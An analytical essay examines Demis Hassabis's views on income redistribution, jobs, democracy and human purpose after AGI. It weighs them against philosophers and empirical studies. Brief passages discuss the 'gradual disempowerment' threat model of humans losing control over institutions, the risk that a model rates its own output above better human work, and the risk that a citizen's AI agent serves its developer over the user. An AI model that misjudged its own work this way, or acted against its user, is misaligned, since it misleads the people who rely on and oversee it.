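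Under a negative income tax, the state pays people who earn less than a set threshold a fixed share of the gap between their income and the threshold. With a threshold of $30,000 and a rate of 50%, someone with no income would receive $15,000 and someone earning $20,000 would receive $5,000. This might be a policy of least regret because the scheme stays small if AI displaces few workers and grows without a new law if it displaces many.

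A negative income tax would be hard to fund if hardly anyone earned a wage. Nearly everyone would qualify for the full payment and there would be almost no wages left to tax, so the money would have to come from the owners of the machines. The tax also would not change who owns the machines. Other proposals would, and *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Ho, 2026) sorts the main plans for universal redistribution into a simple taxonomy.

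The negative income tax is his colleagues' proposal, and Hassabis had no scheme of his own to offer at Stanford in May 2026.

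## What people would still do, and what power they would keep

Hassabis has said more about jobs than about how to share wealth. He expects AI tools to make people far more productive until AGI arrives. After that, he expects people to keep the roles that nobody wants a machine to fill.

### Work before AGI

In April 2025, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had a plan for the disruption to jobs. Hassabis described a new kind of job in which a person manages AI agents. The agents would do the mundane work, such as background research. The person would still come up with the idea for a research paper, know why the question was worth asking, and write the final version. He expected some disruption, but thought that jobs would be better and more fulfilling on balance, as with earlier technologies.

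A year later he told the Stanford students that AI could leave them "super powered" for at least the next ten years, according to McDowell's transcript. An expert programmer might take on projects a hundred times larger, and people who had never learned to code could build their ideas. He thought small ventures might replace some big companies, but added "I don't know". He still advised studying mathematics and computer science, because people who understand how the tools work will get more out of them.

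Hassabis expects people to go on working with AI as their tool for ten years, but he forecasts AGI around 2030 or sooner. People would therefore still be working this way six years or more after machines could match them at every mental task. He may be counting the decade or more that he told Levy AGI would need to change factories and the rest of the physical world. That delay would protect an electrician much better than a programmer, whose employer can install new software in a day.

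Hassabis reserves the choice of research questions for people until AGI arrives, but AGI as he defines it could choose them just as well. He told Perrigo that existing AI lacked "hypothesis generation", and that the real test was whether a machine could come up with a conjecture as interesting as the famous unsolved ones. A machine that passed would be able to choose good research questions.

People could still decide which answers they want. A patients' charity chooses which disease to spend money on without knowing how to cure it, and it could keep doing so if machines did all the research. But its ability to choose depends more on its power over the money than on skill.

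### Jobs that people want a person to do

In June 2025, Levy argued to Hassabis that new technology has usually created new jobs to replace the old ones, but AGI could do the new jobs too. Hassabis answered that people will not want a machine to do some things, and gave nursing as his example. An AI system might help a doctor with a diagnosis, but he did not think patients would want a robot nurse, because human empathy is part of the care.

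The argument that patients want a human being at the bedside is better than the argument that machines will never be able to nurse, because it holds even if robots become more capable. Similarly, chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades, and people still pay to watch the humans play.

But nurses also give medicines, keep records and lift patients, and few patients would mind a machine doing those things. If those tasks took up 60% of a nurse's hours, a ward with ten nurses could give them to machines and provide the same amount of personal care with four nurses, or keep all ten and give each patient two and a half times as much. The choice would depend on who pays. Cheap goods would leave people more money to spend on human company, so demand for nurses might grow, but only if patients who had lost their wages had some other income.

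Hassabis's reply shows that some paid work could survive AGI. But Levy questioned whether enough new jobs would appear to replace the old ones, and one example doesn't settle that.

### How his colleagues see it

Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, told Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that the jobs most exposed to AI are those a person can do entirely on a laptop over the internet. He said physical trades such as plumbing should last longer because robots are further behind. He also doubted that people could keep earning their share of the economy's output through their labour.

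Legg and Hassabis would differ on how safe some jobs are. A plumber is fairly safe by Legg's rule until robots improve, but has little protection under Hassabis's, since hardly anyone cares whether a human fixes the pipe. A novelist looks exposed by Legg's rule because the work is done on a laptop, but might keep an audience if readers want books by people.

*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. People would then have to work out how to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" a network of agents and other people. According to *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026), the essay holds that performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group fills a role. In Hassabis's nursing example, by contrast, it matters very much who fills the role.

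Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts that anyone or anything can fill a role, but says a named person must own the system and be accountable for it. If the law required this, some human jobs would remain whatever machines could do. Those jobs might be uncomfortable, because the owner would have to answer for decisions made by agents that keep regrouping and that no board can easily inspect.

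*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an earlier paper on societies of agents, says that "centaur" workflows, in which people and AI work as a team, are already reshaping every knowledge profession. Hassabis expects something close to this before AGI. The term comes from chess, where a person with a computer could once beat a computer alone, until the programs became so strong that the person had little to add.

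In July 2026, Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, sketched a future in which people work shorter hours by choice. Hassabis asks which jobs will still need people, while in Krier's sketch people may work even though they don't have to. This makes Levy's objection less pressing, because nobody would need a job to live. But Krier's future depends more than Hassabis's on the wealth-sharing schemes that Hassabis has left to others.

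Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, is more worried about the transition. Baird profiled him for the Guardian in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* (2026). Gabriel now leads a team that studies how AGI would affect the economy, politics and social relations, according to *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese summary of the profile. Like Hassabis, he compares the change to the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks things will probably get worse before they get better. He believes AI could bring unprecedented flourishing if societies manage its risks and distribute power well.

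None of this is a company position. The DeepMind Institute published the essay by Bratton and colleagues, and its publications represent their authors' views, not Google's. In their introduction to the institute, Hassabis, Manyika and Legg wrote that researchers there and elsewhere "will not always agree" (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

### Who chooses the questions

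In Hassabis's own best-known projects, people chose the problem and the machine found the answer, which fits the division of labour he expects before AGI. Go came with rules and a clear way to win. Protein folding, which had interested him since he was a student, also had a clear objective. He told the Stanford audience that AlphaGo came up with strategies nobody had seen in a game people have played for more than 2,000 years. He considered those strategies novel, but added that there are levels of creativity beyond that.

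Both projects are older than today's agents, so they are a poor guide to how long people will go on choosing the questions. In April 2025 Perrigo asked how far off an automated researcher that could contribute meaningfully to AI research was, and Hassabis said a few years. He said coding assistants were getting good but could not yet structure an operating system as beautifully as the best programmers. Such design takes judgement, as choosing a question does, and he expected machines to acquire it fairly soon.

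The person who writes the final paper also has to check the agents' work. People might keep doing this longer than they keep choosing the research question. A model could rate its own output above better work by a person, which would be a reason not to leave the checking to it.

Most paid work is not research. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. These projects are the kind of laptop work that Legg considers most exposed. The best agent managed 2.5% at first, but Hassabis told the Stanford audience that agents started to become really useful in 2026.

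While agents still fail at many such projects, a manager who can tell good work from bad has plenty to do, and this is the job Hassabis described in 2025. But if agents succeeded 95% of the time, the same manager could oversee many more projects, and the people who used to carry them out could not all become managers. His account of what people can contribute alongside agents is easier to accept than his expectation that new jobs will make up for the old ones.

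### Labour, revolt and democracy

Losing a job also means losing the ability to strike. Perrigo told Hassabis that the West became democratic largely because citizens could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state. AGI would seem to remove both powers. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and a revolt is much harder if the government no longer depends on human soldiers and police who might refuse to fire.

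"Maybe," Hassabis replied. He said that people might have to evolve "something else that's better" than democracy, though he did not know what. He said democracy had problems and was not a panacea, and he half remembered Churchill's remark that it is the least bad form of government. But earlier in the interview he had defended Google's work with governments, partly by saying that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted any more.

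Hassabis's answer doesn't resolve the problem Perrigo raised, which was what would make the powerful listen to everyone else once they no longer needed them. Even with a better constitution, the powerful would still need a reason to obey it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops this worry more fully. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Along with votes and laws, these needs help keep institutions responsive to people. As AI becomes cheaper or better in each role, competition pushes institutions to replace people with it, because those that don't fall behind. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies might resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Losing influence in one area also leads to losses in others. For example,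 companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. No AI system has to rebel or seize power for this to happen, and people might never be able to reverse it.

The best answer to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would have AI too. People would also start out with votes, property and courts. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, an ordinary citizen could have an agent that read every bill, watched officials, found allies and warned when people were losing control. Pensioners already have political influence even though they cannot strike. They vote in large numbers, and governments are afraid to cut their pensions.

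I find this answer convincing as an account of what could happen, but less convincing as a forecast. Pensioners live in countries whose governments still need most other adults to work and pay taxes, and nobody has seen how much power votes give people when a government needs hardly anyone's work or taxes. The citizen's agent would also have to act in the citizen's interests. Huxiu explains that Gabriel's team treats the alignment of an AI agent as a matter between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. The developer's interests may differ from the user's, particularly when the user wants to limit the developer's power.

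Seeing the danger may not be enough to stop it either, and Hassabis has described an example in his own industry. He told the Stanford audience that the leading AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all were careful, but any one of them gains by rushing. According to McDowell's transcript, he said the heads of the companies all want to avoid a catastrophe, and he thought governments would have to help change the incentives. If a handful of well-informed executives cannot slow down together, millions of citizens might also fail to, even with good advice from their agents.

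Hassabis wants people to keep control of the big decisions. He proposed at Stanford that companies build the first AGI systems purely as tools, and that scientists use them to work out what consciousness is. Society could then decide whether to make machines that seem conscious. His plan assumes that the public will still be able to refuse such machines after AGI is built.

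## Meaning, purpose and the call for new philosophers

On the Davos panel in January 2026, Hassabis said that the problem of sharing the wealth "may be easier to solve, strangely, than what happens to the human condition", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He reasoned that people get more from their jobs than an income.

### What he is asking philosophers to do

Hassabis has asked for help with three different tasks, usually without separating them. One is the "new political philosophy" for a world of abundance that he mentioned to Perrigo. Existing theory leaves a gap here because much of what it says about justice assumes scarcity. David Hume argued in 1751 that if nature gave everyone all they wanted, nobody would need rules about property. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), counted moderate scarcity among the conditions that make justice necessary. But radical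 abundance would remove only some scarcity. The best locations, high status and control of the AI systems would still be scarce, so the old theories would still apply to the things people were most likely to fight over.

Another task is to help society give up what Hassabis, speaking to Levy, called zero-sum thinking. This mostly takes persuasion. A philosopher can work out whether one group's gain is another's loss in a particular case, but people who have lost out before will want to see the gains reach them, and that depends on governments. Zero-sum thinking is also correct when applied to positional goods.

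The third task, which he returns to most, is to explain what people would live for. At Stanford he added the question of what is virtuous, a question of ethics that is broader than purpose. His best-known phrase, "a new philosophy of how to live", combines several of these. He used it with Perrigo at the end of an answer about democracy, right after mentioning political philosophy.

### His own answer

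Hassabis gave his fullest answer on meaning to Kantrowitz in Davos. He said that people get much of their purpose from their jobs, as he does from science, so automation would change the human condition, though not necessarily for the worse. He noted that people already do many things for reasons other than money, such as art, extreme sports and polar exploration. On the panel that week, he predicted more sophisticated versions of these activities, as well as exploration of the stars. At Stanford, he offered no answer on meaning. He told humanities students that their time had come, and McDowell's transcript ends with his advice to "double down your own agency".

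His main evidence comes from games. Kantrowitz had watched a documentary about DeepMind and felt sorry for the players its programs had beaten, including Lee Sedol. Hassabis replied that chess was more popular than ever and that audiences wanted to watch Magnus Carlsen play other people. They also still enjoy watching the 100 metres, although vehicles are much faster than Usain Bolt.

These examples show that people can care about doing something a machine does better. But few people build their lives around polar exploration, and most of those who paint or climb also have a job or a pension. Hassabis himself gets his purpose from science and is building AGI to do science, yet nothing on his list explains what a scientist would do afterwards.

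### Answers already in print

Philosophers have worked for some time on what makes a life meaningful. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the American philosopher Susan Wolf writes that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person must care about something, it must be worth caring about, and the person must be actively engaged with it. Someone who loves spending every day on puzzles may not meet this standard, because puzzles may not be worth that devotion. A doctor who saves lives but is bored by the work also falls short, because she doesn't care about it. Wolf treats meaning as separate from both happiness and morality, so a person could be comfortable, content and good and still lack it.

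Wolf's definition helps identify which activities AGI would threaten. Cancer research is worth doing mainly because patients need the cure. Someone who spends ten years finding a cure that a machine has already found may be just as absorbed, but the work has lost most of its value to anyone else. Bringing up a child or looking after a friend is different, since much of the value lies in who does it. Wolf admits that she has no complete theory of what makes something objectively worthwhile. People would need one after AGI, because they could no longer point to the usefulness of their work.

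In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits considered what people would do if nothing useful were left to do. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but accepts a rule against it because the rule makes golf possible. Suits then imagined a utopia where machines supply every good, all scientific questions have been answered and nobody has psychological troubles. People there can still build houses or investigate nature, but they could get the house or the answer on request, so both activities have become games. Suits concluded that games would be the only thing left to do, and that they are therefore the ideal of existence.

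Polar exploration already fits Suits's definition of a game, because aircraft land at the South Pole and people who ski there have chosen the harder way. If machines reached other stars first, human voyages there might become the same kind of activity. At the end of Suits's book, his spokesman, the Grasshopper, fears that people who discovered their whole lives were games would decide such lives were hardly worth living. Suits never fully answers that fear, which is close to the one Hassabis wants philosophers to address.

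In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who made the dangers of advanced AI widely known with *Superintelligence*, distinguishes losing one's job from a more thorough kind of redundancy, in which leisure loses its point too. A drug could make people fit without going to the gym, and a machine could predict their taste in furniture better than they could. A robot might even do some of a parent's work better. Bostrom told The Independent that he hoped people would become "more broad-minded" about what they might want in the deep future, and his utopia extends to any conscious being, including AI systems.

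Bostrom replies that pleasure does not need a purpose, nor do rich experiences, such as seeing something beautiful and understanding it. People can also do things for their own sake, or adopt goals that require their own effort, as Suits's game players do. Some purposes come from ties to other people and to the past. If a grandmother wants her grandson to sing at her birthday, a better singer cannot do it for him, and a community that wants to keep up a tradition has to take part in it.

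The last group of purposes is the most promising, because the reason for the effort comes from someone else rather than from a rule the person made up. But Bostrom assumes a world whose practical and political problems are solved. He does not explain how an unemployed 45-year-old in the 2030s would move from a career to that kind of life, and he leaves open how much natural purpose would remain for most people.

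Philosophy therefore seems to have some ideas ready. Even Keynes, the kind of economist Hassabis would like to see again, had considered the problem. At Stanford, Levin reminded Hassabis of the essay Keynes wrote during the Depression about the lives of his generation's grandchildren. Keynes predicted that the economic problem could be solved within a hundred years, by about 2030, and that people's permanent problem would then be how to use their freedom to live well. He dreaded the adjustment people would have to make.

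A new Kant would also need time. Kant spent about ten years on the *Critique of Pure Reason*, and in October 2026 Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years. New philosophers are most needed for the political task, because existing political theories assume conditions that might change. For questions of purpose, testing and spreading existing answers might help more.

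### Replies to the worry

Unlike Hassabis, Dario Amodei, who sat beside him in Davos, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the economic question seemed harder to him than the question of meaning. He argued that most people are not the best in the world at anything and that this does not bother them much, just as he enjoys swimming and video games although others are far better at them. He thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labour.

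This is a good answer to the fear of being outperformed, but a weaker one to the fear of not being needed. An average teacher is not the best in the world, but her thirty pupils would have no lesson without her. Relationships also depend on work more than Amodei acknowledges, since many people meet their friends and partners at work. Providing for others is also part of some relationships, as when a father takes pride in supporting his family.

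The economist Tyler Cowen expects the opposite problem, that people will have too much meaning because they will have to rebuild their institutions. Courts, schools and tax systems would all need to change, and the work would matter a great deal. His prediction is plausible for the first decade or two, but the rebuilding would eventually end unless the institutions kept breaking. The prediction also applies best to people who have a say in the rebuilding, since a clerk whose office has closed may experience it only as upheaval.

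Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about biotechnology, objects that cures don't address people's fear of losing agency, or control over their own lives. Her objection counts against Hassabis's plan for winning over the public. He said at Stanford that the industry should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer", so that people could see why those building AI are excited. A cure would do enormous good and might well make AI more popular, but a patient can be grateful for a drug and still object that a few companies are deciding how everyone will live. Hassabis's advice to students about agency shows that he takes this fear seriously, though he has much less to offer against it than against disease.

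David Chapman, author of the online book *Meaningness*, would question the search for a great new philosophical system. He rejects both the belief that life has a fixed meaning to discover and the belief that it has none. He thinks meaning is real but shifting and without clear boundaries, and that it arises as people deal with one another and the world. If he is right, a good outcome from AGI would neither supply a purpose nor abolish every purpose, and people would go on finding meaning in particular situations. That is reassuring, but it gives little guidance to a society that has to decide which of those situations to preserve.

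### Go after AlphaGo

Go is the closest thing to an experiment on how people react when a machine overtakes them at something they have devoted their lives to. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the alternatives a superhuman Go program would have chosen, using 58 billion simulated positions. The players' decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

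The study compares periods, so it cannot rule out every other cause, but the timing and the new moves suggest that AI was the cause. This fits what Hassabis told Kantrowitz about the best current player, a South Korean who was about 15 when AlphaGo beat Lee. He has grown up with AlphaGo's ideas, has the highest rating ever, and may be stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

Lee, however, retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been the only reason. His account is still consistent with the study, because AI can teach players who love finding good moves even though those who live to be the best at Go can never again achieve that, however well they play.

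Shin and colleagues measured the quality of moves, which is weak evidence of whether the players found their lives meaningful. Go is also an unusually favourable case for Hassabis, because its obstacles were always unnecessary. A machine that could overcome them took away nothing anyone depended on, and the professionals kept their prize money and their audience. A researcher who works on malaria because children are dying of it would lose that purpose if a machine could do the work, and Go players never had a purpose of that kind. The evidence from Go supports Hassabis about art and sport but hardly bears on science, nursing or farming.

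### Life without paid work

Research on unemployment is more worrying. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009), in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health*, combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. They found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of those with jobs. In the studies that followed people, mental health got worse when they lost a job and better when they found one, so the gap is not just due to troubled people being more likely to be out of work. Among German men in the 1980s, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) found that the loss of income accounted for much less of the drop in life satisfaction than unemployment itself did.

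A government cheque can replace a lost wage, but not the other things a job provides. In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed and left most families without a wage. The villagers had more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, and men walked slowly along the street with nowhere to be. Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a structure to the day, contact outside the family, a shared purpose, a status and a reason to be active.

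OpenResearch, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, tested the effects of regular cash payments. It gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In the first results, published in 2024, those who received $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be employed, worked about 1.3 hours a week less and spent more time on leisure than the comparison group. They also had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but the difference had gone by the second.

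The trial shows that a regular income did not make people give up work or become discouraged. But most of them kept their jobs and everybody knew the money would stop, so it cannot show how they would live without jobs. The unemployment studies do cover people without jobs, but those people had lost them against their will while most people around them kept working, and many felt ashamed. After AGI, being out of work might not be shameful.

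Shame does seem to matter. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job. But Marienthal shows that having unemployed neighbours is not enough to make unemployment bearable, at least when everyone is also poor.

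Retired people with a decent pension are probably the best available guide to the world Hassabis hopes for, because they have money and company and nobody expects them to work. But unlike a 20-year-old who has never had a job, they can look back on decades in which others needed them. None of these studies covers a generation that never worked.

### Cave's essay and the institute

The DeepMind Institute's first reply to the call came from Stephen Cave, a philosopher who directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough and that people also need visions of a good future. If AGI is going to transform society, he argues, they must decide which transformations they want. He proposes a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope" that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth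 century, when several governments pursued perfect societies with terrible consequences. In his proposal, AGI would help establish the conditions for human flourishing.

Focusing on conditions is sensibly humble, since a society can provide health, time, education and safety without ruling on what its members should live for. But it leaves Hassabis's third request largely unanswered, because he is asking what people would do once those conditions were met.

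In *Protopia*, the American technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026) calls utopia impossible because progress needs the pressure of new problems, and undesirable because it would quickly become boring and one person's utopia would be another's prison. He prefers "protopia", a future that gets slightly better all the time and in which each benefit brings new problems. Real obstacles would then never run out, which would settle the worry about purpose in a way Suits did not consider. But this depends on people solving the new problems. If AGI solves them faster, people could still have nothing useful to do.

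The institute can claim to have opened the question to outsiders. Cave does not work for Google, and Curi reported that the institute wants to make complex academic research accessible to the public. Its directors also tolerate some awkward ideas. According to Constantin, Legg told the Financial Times at the launch that Amodei's call to slow the release of new models was "worth considering".

The DeepMind Institute remains under the company's control, however. All three of its directors hold senior posts at Google or Alphabet, and one of them edits the essays. The institute presents its work as thinking "from the lab that pioneered the field" and describes its essays as conversation starters. Of its five launch essays, only Cave's is mainly about what sort of future to want. The company also already had philosophers on staff when Hassabis made his appeal in 2025. Iason Gabriel, for example,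 had worked there for about eight years.

An independent philosopher might conclude that people would live better if AGI were built much later or never. Publishing an essay that argued this would be good evidence that the institute wants a real answer. But the institute would have no power to act on that conclusion, and its own directors are among the people who do.
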